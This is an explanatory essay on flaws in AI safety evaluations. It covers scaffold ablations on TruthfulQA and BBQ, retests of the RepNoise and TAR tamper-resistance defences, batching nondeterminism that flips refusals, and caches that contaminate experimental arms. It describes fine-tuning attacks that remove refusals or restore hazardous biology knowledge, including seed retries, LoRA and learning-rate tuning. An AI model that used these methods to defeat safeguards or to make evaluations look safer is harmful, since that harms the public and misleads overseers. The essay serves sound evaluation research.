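Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA scores, but those scores fell the most. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the project, the author found the explanation by accident while tracing the text that each call received. The markers for the answer options appeared in only 0–4% of the worker prompts examined.

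Suppose a BBQ-style passage mentions an older man and a younger man in a phone shop, and the question is who found the phone hard to use. The choices are the older man, the younger man and "cannot be determined". The passage doesn't include the answer, so "cannot be determined" is correct.

1. The splitting call reads the whole item and writes sub-questions, including "Who found the phone hard to use?"
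2. A worker sees only that sub-question. Nothing tells it that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer, so it may guess the older man.
3. The reducer sees the original item with its choices, but it also has the worker's guess, and may pick the matching letter.

In the direct arm, the model chooses from a list, while in the map-reduce arm, workers answer an open question and the reducer converts their answers into a choice. The arms therefore differ both in how the system divides the work and in what kind of question the model answers in most calls.

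Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the fall. On a separate set of 200 items, asking five models to reason step by step with the options still in view changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on those items by 5.5 to 30 points.

The missing options don't lower scores everywhere, however. The sycophancy items are multiple choice too, and their average score barely changed. Map-reduce also didn't significantly lower scores on a control set of 500 factual questions about AI. This may be because those questions have two possible answers, often yes and no, which a worker could infer from the question itself.

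### Passing the options on

To test the explanation, Gringras changed the scaffold so that every worker received the answer options and an instruction to consider them. Five models then repeated a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ items. The share of the fall that the repair recovered is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{map-reduce}}{\text{direct} - \text{map-reduce}}.$$

These are the scores from the June 2026 version of the paper:

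| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Recovery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% (71–104%) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% (47–100%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% (49–83%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% (20–58%) |
| Llama 4 | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | none |

The June version concluded from this table that 40–89% of the fall came from question format and 11–60% from real disruption to the model's reasoning. These ranges span the results for four models and don't include the uncertainty within each model. Opus had the largest share from format (89%, with 11% from disruption), and GPT-5.2 had the smallest (40%, with 60% from disruption). Neither range includes Llama 4, whose score went down after the repair.

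The June version listed scoring as a third source of error without assigning it a share, but its effect can be large. Under map-reduce, the program could not read 5.8% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.9% for direct calls. Opus's score on those tests fell 9.2 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and 5.3 points if they were left out. On the free-text items, an earlier keyword-based scorer agreed only weakly with the AI judge, and one DeepSeek result changed from −14.2 points to +3.6 when the judge replaced the keyword scorer.

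In October, Gringras revised the paper and dropped the split between format and reasoning. The revised recovery figures are similar, at 40–91% for four models and zero for Llama 4, but they don't measure the share of the fall due to format. The answer options also show a worker which misconceptions are relevant and whether "cannot be determined" is allowed, so restoring them could improve the worker's reasoning as well as the format. The unrecovered part is just as hard to label, since a repaired worker still receives a sub-question instead of the original question and may lack other details.

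Another piece of evidence for the split had failed. Five models answered 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with and without a scaffold labelled map-reduce. Within each format the scaffold made almost no difference, and the June version presented this as confirmation that format was responsible. But the scaffold sent the full question, including any options, to every call, so the arm meant to show the effect of losing the options never removed them. By the dilution formula, the result would be near zero however harmful the loss was. Counting the worker prompts without options would have revealed the error. Gringras had already made the stronger claim in a policy brief published in February.

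### The same items in two formats

The direct comparison between formats survives, with some qualifications. Rewriting an item as an open-ended question moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points:

| Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| AI facts (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
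| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

In June, the BBQ difference was 16.2 points, so the October correction removed more than two-thirds of it.

The scoring method changed along with the format. A program matched multiple-choice answers to a key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged open-ended answers, using different instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically. The factual control, MMLU, was supposed to rule this out, but it had only ten items. Five models and two configurations gave 100 answers in each format, so the one-point drop in the open-ended score amounts to a single answer. The drop is evidence against a judge that is lenient about everything, but not against one that is lenient about bias or sycophancy. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts. Gringras acknowledges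 that having people rescore the answers without knowing their source would be a stronger check.

A model's score in one format is a poor predictor of its score in the other. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, while Opus did best in open-ended form. If the two arms of an ablation differ in format, that difference alone can therefore produce a gap in scores as large as many safety measures do.

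### Showing that a difference is small

The other two scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 points. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough to show that a scaffold is harmless, because a small or noisy study can miss real harm. According to the study's power calculation, a test with 500 items per arm would reliably detect a fall of about 5.8 points from a 90% baseline, but it would miss a 3-point fall more than half the time.

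An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, here 2 points in either direction, and then tests two hypotheses about the true difference $D$:

$$D \le -2 \quad\text{and}\quad D \ge +2.$$

The researcher can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin only if the data reject both hypotheses, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed. Both differences were also statistically significant, because 60,000 answers are enough to show that an effect exists even when it is small.

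Whether a difference is small enough to ignore depends on the baseline failure rate. Gringras chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. That threshold seems reasonable for a system that fails on 30% of items, but for one that fails on 2%, it would allow failures to double.

The average can also meet the margin when individual results do not. The multi-agent scaffold lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the margin separately. The BBQ loss came from items where the passage gives the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, even though this scaffold kept the answer choices.

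Equivalence testing doesn't protect against contamination either. If a guardrail is left on in the control arm, the two arms really are equivalent, and a large enough study will show this with high confidence. A milder form of this problem may have affected the ReAct result. ReAct called the model again only after the model used a tool, which happened in just 24% of the runs with records. In the rest, ReAct was a direct call with a longer prompt. If the repeated calls caused the whole effect, the fall would be about 3 points in the runs that had them, which is outside the equivalence margin. This is a rough estimate, because the longer prompt could have effects of its own.

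### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The average change in sycophancy was near zero, but the models differed most on this measure. Under map-reduce, Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items.

One possible reason is that the splitting call dropped the answer options but sometimes kept the user's opinions. Gringras searched the sub-questions for political leanings, values and views that users had mentioned, and found them in 50.4% of Opus's items and 25.8% of Llama 4's. Across five models, sycophancy rose by 6.2 points on items where the sub-questions included these details and fell by 4.3 points on the rest. This fits the idea that map-reduce helps when it hides the user's opinions from the workers, but doesn't prove it, because each model wrote its own sub-questions and the items on which it repeated the user's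 views may differ in other ways.

Gemini is missing from this comparison because of a configuration fault. All 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The June version had ranked Gemini 3 Pro the most sycophantic of the six models based on those answers, 6.0% of which were non-sycophantic.

A second fault was a configuration error that limited scaffolded answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), the same as direct answers, instead of the planned 2,048. A model that runs out of tokens can stop before it gives its answer letter. Gemini's safety score falls by 1.6 points under ReAct if unreadable multiple-choice answers count as unsafe, but rises by 0.6 points if they are left out.

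### When the loss is real

The missing options invalidate the comparison as a test of whether delegation weakens a model's values. The June version called the fall "operationally real", which is true for someone who uses the scaffold as built, because the system gives them worse answers whatever the cause.

Real users seldom supply lettered options, but they do supply details that a scaffold can lose. Suppose a patient asks which of three painkillers is safe with her prescription, and the scaffold doesn't pass the prescription to the worker that checks for interactions. The reducer might catch the omission, since it receives the original question, or it might use the worker's answer as is. The answer could then harm her even if the model's values had not changed.

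The results also suggest a change that missing answer options cannot explain. XSTest and OR-Bench have no answer options, and their combined score improved under map-reduce. But 375 of the 500 items are harmless requests, so a system that refuses less often will usually score better, even if it also refuses fewer unsafe requests. In the June version, Llama 4 refused 88.1% of the 125 unsafe requests when called directly and 62.3% under map-reduce, a drop of about 32 requests. Perhaps the sub-questions looked harmless once separated from the original request.

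A study of a scaffold can serve both purposes by running three arms: direct calls, the scaffold as built, and the scaffold with the missing text restored. On the sampled items, GPT-5.2's score falls by 14.5 points with the scaffold as built and by 8.7 points with the answer options restored. A developer could make that repair without changing the model.

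## Tamper-resistant safeguards retested with different training defaults

Gringras changed the software around each model but not its weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can also change the weights, and a short round of fine-tuning on harmful examples usually stops the model from refusing. Some researchers therefore try to build safeguards into the weights so that later fine-tuning doesn't remove them.

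Researchers test such a safeguard by running the same fine-tuning attack on a defended model and an undefended copy, then measuring how harmful each has become. If only the undefended copy becomes harmful, the safeguard appears to work. But an undefended model is so easy to break that even an attack with poorly chosen settings will usually succeed on it, so that success doesn't show that the attack was strong enough to test the safeguard.

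Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024. One was Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues had published earlier in 2024. RepNoise trains a model until its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, so that an attacker has nothing to restore. Rosati and colleagues reported that a defended Llama 2 7B Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, could break the defence.

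The other was Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its main version aims to remove from Llama 3 8B knowledge that would help someone make weapons. Training first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text (the forget set) towards random vectors, while training on other text (the retain set) keeps the model useful. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjusts the starting weights so that the attacks fail. The model is tested on WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that TAR averaged 31.3% after 28 attacks, compared with 57–60% for four other methods, and claimed resistance to attacks of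 up to 5,000 steps.

### The order of the training examples

Fine-tuning software normally shuffles the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed. The order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left. In the official RepNoise code, shuffling was off, and the model always chose the most probable next token when it answered the test questions. Every repeat of an attack therefore gave the same score, which a researcher might have taken as a sign of reliability.

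Qi and colleagues kept the published model, code, data and scoring, and reproduced the reported scores without shuffling. They then turned shuffling on and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five defended models scored almost the same as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so they were accurate, but each was only one of many possible outcomes.

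TAR's code specified shuffling, but a Hugging Face library that prepares the data for training could replace the random order with a fixed one, or replace the user's seed with its own default. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data before passing it to the library, then ran three of the original attacks on a later version of TAR with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

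Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the seed fault and found that it had also affected TAR's training. Because the library kept using its default seed, every data order in their tests had already been used in TAR's simulated attacks. The fault therefore hid the variation between runs and may have given the defence an advantage it would not have against a real attacker.

An attacker can simply try again with another seed. If each run succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

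$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If $q = 0.3$, a researcher who runs the attack once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of breaking it at least once. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds.

### Replacing the trainer

Rosati and colleagues wrote their own training code for the attack on RepNoise. When Qi and colleagues replaced it with Hugging Face's standard trainer, the attack broke RepNoise more consistently, and the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. The standard trainer also made most attacks on TAR more stable and more successful.

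One reason may be an error in the RepNoise code. Training software adds filler tokens to short examples so that all the examples in a batch have the same length, and it should ignore the filler when it calculates weight updates. The RepNoise code treated both the filler and the user's question as text for the model to learn, so part of each training step went into material of little use to an attacker.

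Qi and colleagues describe the trainer as the only difference between the two sets of RepNoise results, but their appendix lists others. The new code trained the model only on the replies, and at test time it sampled answers at temperature 0.9 instead of always taking the most probable token. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from the trainer. The comparison between the defended and undefended models is still fair, because both had the new settings.

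Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. It is unclear which way this overlap biases the results, because the questions were used in both the defence and the attack. They kept the overlap in their main retest so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

### The same questions in a chat template

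The first version of TAR could also fail without fine-tuning. The usual way to score WMDP is to give the model the bare question and take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as its answer. Scored this way, the model got about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the questions in Llama 3's chat template, and the score rose above 45%. Because the model tended to answer in sentences with this template, they had GPT-4o or human readers identify the option it had chosen, and counted a reply as wrong if it named none.

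This test changed the template and the scoring method and added a marker at the start of the text. A further experiment kept the letter-probability scoring and varied only the template and the marker. The table gives the percentage of biology questions each model answered correctly.

| Chat template | Start marker | Undefended | TAR version 1 | Apparent reduction, version 1 | TAR version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
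| no | no | 71.1 | 24.0 | 47.1 points | 28.1 |
| no | yes | 73.2 | 39.8 | 33.4 points | 24.3 |
| yes | no | 56.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 points | 25.1 |
| yes | yes | 50.2 | 35.4 | 14.8 points | 25.1 |

Adding the marker to the bare question raised the undefended model's score by 2 points and version 1's by 16. Version 1 looks safest in the first row, which follows the standard prompt format of EleutherAI's harness and omits both the template and the marker. The 14.8-point figure exaggerates in the other direction, because letter-probability scoring is poorly suited to chat replies and lowers the undefended model's score too.

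Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to the training data. The retain set included instructions and replies that contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so TAR was training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The format of this material may be why the knowledge came back in a chat template. In the terms used earlier, the treatment arm had an altered safeguard.

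For version 2, Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained again with the same method and settings. Its WMDP score stays near 25%, which is chance, in every row of the table. But Qi and colleagues found that version 2 often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another model finds the text less predictable. On 100 such questions, average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for version 1 and 16.4 for version 2. A model that produces nonsense whenever it is asked about biology will also score near chance on WMDP, so the low score doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

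The start marker also changes how much TAR seems to damage the model's other abilities. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the undefended model scored 54.9% without the marker and 56.1% with it. TAR version 2 scored 24.9% without it and 0.2% with it. The measured drop from the safeguard is therefore 30 points without the marker and about 56 with it, although the marker changes the undefended model's score by only 1.2 points. Qi and colleagues reported the more favourable figure for each model and benchmark.

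### Faulty settings and weak attacks

Some of these problems are configuration contamination, and others come from the choice of attack or test.

| Problem | Type |
|---|---|
| TAR: the library replaced the user's seed | contamination |
| RepNoise: the attack trained on filler tokens | contamination |
| TAR version 1: the retain set contained forget-set material | contamination |
| RepNoise: the code did not shuffle the data | borderline |
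| TAR: the test used only bare questions and letter probabilities | narrow test |
| TAR: few attacks used the most effective method | weak choice of attacks |

In the borderline case, the code ran as configured, and the result was correct for that order of examples. The mistake was treating that result as true of fine-tuning in general.

The two types need different remedies. Fixing the seed makes the experiment match its description. An experiment with a weak attack already does, so checking the configuration would reveal nothing wrong. Only stronger attacks can show that the conclusion was too broad.

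The most effective attack on TAR used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely defeats TAR, but only two of their 28 attacks used it, and their headline figure was an average. If 26 attacks left the model at 28% on the biology questions and two raised it to 65%, for example, the average would be only about 31%, even though an attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

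Qi and colleagues also found that changing only how the learning rate varied during training turned one unreliable attack on TAR into a consistently successful one. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which should contain no hazardous biology, also restored much of the lost accuracy. This suggests that TAR had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. But when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned TAR on economics texts at a lower learning rate, its score on economics questions rose by 5 points, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Both results can be right, because "harmless fine-tuning" covers many datasets and settings.

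RepNoise had a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two sets of examples. For one set, the test prompts also included an instruction to be obedient, which may have caused part of the effect seen with that set.

Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attacks such a defence resists, rather than dismissing these defences as worthless. Makers of safes do this. One standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

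### The TAR authors' response

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the findings about the seed and the retain set, and revised their paper. When they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five data orders, TAR held for about 500 steps in every run, but the results varied after that. Most of their attacks now last 500 steps, a tenth of the length they originally claimed TAR could resist. Over 26 attacks, the revised average on the biology questions is 35.2%, compared with 61–66% for the other methods. They argue that this is still real progress, especially since TAR trains against attacks of only 64 steps. They also acknowledge that its resistance to LoRA and some learning rates varies.

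The advantage over the other methods is large, and the corrected seed makes it more credible. But the revised paper reports each attack as an average of three seeds, which could hide a successful attack. If one run reached 65% and the other two stayed at 25%, the average would be 38%, which looks like a mostly successful defence. Publishing the highest score alongside the average would show whether this happens.

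### Later tests of seeds and attacks

The choice of seed matters even when nobody is trying to make a model harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions and saved 150 versions. They repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

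A spread of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by 10 points, so a paper that trained one defended and one undefended model could report a 10-point benefit from a defence that does nothing. With five runs in each arm, chance differences between the averages would usually stay within about 5 points. Most of the models Fraser and colleagues trained varied less than this one.

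They also fine-tuned the Llama model on the same questions but with answers it had written itself. This served as a control, because the training process was the same but the content was not new to the model. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, so most of the loss of safety seems to come from the content of the training data rather than the process of fine-tuning.

To address the problem of weak attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including five with added defences. For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could favour models that agree to harmful requests but are too damaged to help with them. Harmfulness was scored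 from 0 to 1, and every model's worst result was above 0.74.

TAR did slightly better than no defence. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama 3 8B, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the knowledge test instead of 45%. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. The low starting point makes the 10% limit very strict for TAR, because it allows a loss of only about ten of the 560 questions. Some effective attacks may have exceeded the limit by a few answers, which would make TAR look more resistant than it is. TamperBench measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't directly test TAR's main claim about hazardous knowledge. It also didn't test RepNoise.

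Defences also have default settings, so tuning only the attack can make them look weaker than they are. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a deliberately weakened attack. On one Qwen model, tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version, tuned or untuned, still scored at least 0.82. Booster's default settings therefore hid its effect against the weakened attack, but they do not explain why it failed against the full-strength one.

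## Batching, caches and evaluation software

In Qi and colleagues' retest of RepNoise, whether an attack worked could depend on the order of the training examples. Even without training, a model server may add up the same numbers in a different order each time it answers a request, which occasionally changes the reply. Caches and the choice of evaluation package can change a score far more.

### How other people's requests can change a reply

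GPUs work most efficiently when they process many requests together, so model servers such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, group waiting requests into batches. The size of each batch depends on how busy the server is.

Batch size affects how the GPU splits up long sums. The GPU rounds every intermediate result, so a different split can give a slightly different total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this effect of batch size as the largest source of variation between identical requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab with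 the explanation, and adds that the arithmetic can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. The user sees variation because each request lands in a different batch.

At temperature 0, such a small shift can change the reply only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. For example, if "I" has a probability of 40.1% and would begin a refusal, while "Here" has 40.0% and would begin a compliant reply, rounding could swap their order and turn the refusal into compliance. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top token's probability varied across hardware and batch settings with a standard deviation of about 0.002 to 0.006 in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 in fp16, a more precise one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, so a model that is nearly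 certain to refuse a request should refuse it in any batch.

### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), accepted to an ICML workshop, reports tests that ran the same prompts under different serving conditions at temperature 0. The protocol counts how often a reply's label changes, for example from refusal to compliance. It also includes knowledge and reasoning questions to show whether batching affects safety more than it affects answers to other questions.

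| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does batch size change labels? | 3 small models, 31,410 scored replies | 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed |
| Do other models behave the same way? | 15 models, 127,224 records | 0.00% to 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model |
| Does it matter which requests share a batch? | 14,250 records | no overall effect found |
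| Do batch-invariant kernels prevent the changes? | 55 prompts flagged by the first study | 22 labels changed without them, none with them |

Scoring errors accounted for much of the first result. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged changes and judged only 17 to be real. The rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the software had labelled differently. The corrected rate for safety questions is about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so scoring errors may explain most of the apparent gap between the two. In the 15-model study, safety and capability labels changed about equally often.

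Software also scored the 15-model study, and nobody corrected the scores by hand, so the 2.39% figure for the most fragile model may be too high. Models whose wording changed most often also had the most label changes, with a correlation of 0.91. This is partly because the scorer cannot give a new label to unchanged text, but wording changes are still an easy warning sign for researchers to check. A model's type of safety training did not predict its fragility.

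The finding on shared batches is weak. The study could detect a change as small as 4.7 points, but Kadadekar could confirm that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If the other requests ran alone, the dilution formula implies that a 21-point effect among the confirmed cases would have appeared as 4.7 points overall. Of the 31 replies that changed direction, 28 became less safe, but this is a very small sample.

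Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Kadadekar turned them on, the text and labels of all 55 replies stayed the same. The start-up logs showed that the kernels had loaded, which served as a manipulation check. The result is good evidence that batching caused the changes seen without these kernels, at least for these prompts on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU.

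### One-point and twenty-point effects

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests to each arm, running the treatment arm one request at a time and the control arm in batches. At worst, every changed label favours the same arm:

| Share of labels that change | Changed replies | Largest shift, compared with a 1-point effect | Largest shift, compared with a 20-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (after correction by hand) | about 2 | 16% | under 1% |
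| 0.51% (before correction) | about 5 | 51% | 3% |
| 2.39% (most fragile of 15 models) | about 24 | 239% | 12% |

Batching therefore could not explain a 20-point effect on any model that Kadadekar tested. It could explain a one-point effect on the most fragile model, though changes in opposite directions usually partly cancel. Across the 15 models, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so the net shift was about a third of all changes. The same ratio would shift the most fragile model's score by about 0.8 points.

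Sampling error is usually a bigger problem than batching for a claimed one-point difference. With 1,000 requests per arm and attack success near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. More requests would shrink that margin but would not remove a consistent shift caused by running the arms in different batches.

These rates come mostly from small models with short contexts, running in fp16. They could be higher in bf16, where rounding errors are larger, or for models that reason at length, since longer outputs give more chances for a near-tie between tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that batch size and number format change the accuracy of reasoning models even at temperature 0.

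Batch-invariant kernels would remove the doubt, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes them as a beta feature that users must turn on with an environment variable. They can also be slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. That would be a large loss for a public service but may be acceptable for an experiment.

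### Stored replies

A cache saves a result so that software can reuse it. The software looks up the result using a key built from details of the request. If the arms differ in a detail that the key leaves out, one arm can receive results saved from the other.

A cache that stores the model's replies is the most dangerous kind for an ablation. The table compares the rules in promptfoo's *Caching*, UK AISI's *Caching* (for Inspect) and *Response Cache* from lmms-eval, a tool for testing models that read images and other media.

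| Tool | On by default? | Main parts of the key | Repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| promptfoo | yes, for 14 days | provider, prompt, provider settings, variables | stored separately, but a rerun can return the same set |
| Inspect | no, but lasts a week once on | model name and address, messages, generation settings, tools, repeat number | stored separately unless the user sets `per_epoch=False` |
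| lmms-eval, simpler cache | no | task name and question ID | one stored reply per question |

Suppose a team's guardrail runs on the same server as the model. The team tests the treatment arm with promptfoo, switches the guardrail off, and runs the control arm the next day. Because the requests are identical, promptfoo can return the treatment arm's cached replies without contacting the server. The measured effect is then zero, whatever the guardrail does. Inspect would do the same with its cache on, because its cache key describes the request but not the software running on the server.

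lmms-eval's simpler cache can return old replies even after the request changes, because its key contains no prompt text. If a team removes a safety system prompt but keeps the task names and question IDs, the control arm can receive replies that the model generated with the safety prompt. The tool's newer cache also checks the task's configuration and the generation settings, and stores replies separately for different model settings. But its documented key doesn't include the full prompt, so a system prompt set elsewhere might not change the key.

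Caches can also spoil repeated trials. NVIDIA's evaluation software builds its cache key from the request data alone, so identical requests share one stored reply when the cache is on. A researcher who asks each of 100 questions ten times at temperature 1 could then get 1,000 replies but only 100 different samples. The model would look perfectly consistent, just as RepNoise did when every repeat used the same data order. Promptfoo avoids this within a run, but rerunning the whole test to check the result can return the first run's answers.

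Cached replies tend to be both identical and unusually fast. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) looked for this combination in a survey of commercial model services. It found 2,040 sets of repeated requests that each produced the same answer every time at temperature 1. Only 14 of those sets were also unusually fast, and none came close to the near-instant speed of a cached reply. Identical answers alone therefore do not prove that a cache was used, since the model may assign nearly all probability to one answer.

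### Stored datasets

An evaluation harness turns a dataset into prompts before querying a model, and some harnesses save those prompts. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference*, the optional flags `--use_cache` and `--cache_requests` store the model's replies and the processed prompts, respectively. A researcher who turns off `--use_cache` to get fresh replies may still be sending old prompts if `--cache_requests` is on.

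lmms-eval's *User Guide* tells users to refresh this cache themselves when they change the dataset configuration. Suppose a team runs its control arm first, and then adds a safety instruction to every question in the configuration. Without a refresh, the treatment arm may receive the control arm's prompts. The model would write new replies and their wording might vary, so the run would look normal even though nobody had applied the treatment.

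An updated chat template could cause a similar problem. A copy of EleutherAI's code on Hugging Face uses the tokenizer or template name to distinguish cached prompts. If a template's text changes but its name does not, as happened when Llama 3.1's template gained date lines, a user could not tell from the name alone that the cached prompts were out of date.

### Stored computation

The third kind of cache stores part of the model's calculation for text it has already processed. If 1,000 requests start with the same system prompt, the server can process that prompt once and reuse the results. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the server divides text into blocks and builds each block's key from the tokens in that block and everything before it. The key also covers images and any added weights. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports that this cache is on by default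 in vLLM 0.29.0, with blocks of 16 tokens.

If two arms share their first 40 tokens and then differ, they can share two full 16-token blocks. The third block contains the difference, so the server computes it separately for each arm. A safety prompt in the treatment arm cannot leak into the control arm this way unless the software has a bug. Repeated trials also remain separate, because the model still generates a new reply for each one. Reusing a prefix might change the rounding slightly, as a different batch can, but vLLM treats the outputs as unaffected.

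A damaged cache block would be more serious, because it would affect every request that reused it. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a vLLM user reported that requests with the same system prompt produced endless repetition until someone edited the prompt slightly. The user suspected the prefix cache but had not confirmed it. In an ablation of a system prompt, such a fault could affect every request in one arm and none in the other.

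Researchers can separate the arms by giving each its own salt, an extra value that vLLM adds to the cache key without changing the prompt. This is harder with commercial services, since UK AISI lists Anthropic as the only provider that lets users turn prefix caching off. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) instead started each system prompt with a unique string. That string is part of the model's input, so both arms would need one.

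### A cache comparison with different prompts

There seems to be no published case of a cache spoiling a safety result. The closest documented case is in *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026), which studies how to reuse stored computation when the surrounding text has changed. This reuse is approximate, so the system recalculates some of the stored values.

One study compared runs that reused the cache with ordinary runs. On general knowledge questions, the cache-reuse code inserted an extra newline into every prompt the researchers checked, so the two arms had different prompts before any approximation began. On a set of maths problems, the starting prompts were identical. The researchers found the fault with a control run that repaired everything. Such a run should match the ordinary one, so any remaining difference points to something other than the approximation.

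A second fault in the same study made every run silently use the default threshold, so its first test of several threshold settings gave nearly identical results. After the fix, the system rejected stored material 32, 17, 4 and 0 times as the researchers raised the threshold, which confirmed that the setting had taken effect.

### The same models under 612 conditions

Settings that researchers choose openly can also reverse a comparison. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. The scoring method either read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The valid combinations produced 612 scores.

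Their rank-flip rate measures how often the less common winner of a comparison comes out ahead. If model A scores higher in $N_A$ of $N$ configurations and model B in $N_B$, then

$$\text{rank-flip rate} = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}.$$

The rate is zero if the order never reverses, and its maximum is 50%. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair of models on each benchmark. The last column shows how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

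| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen (hateful text) | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
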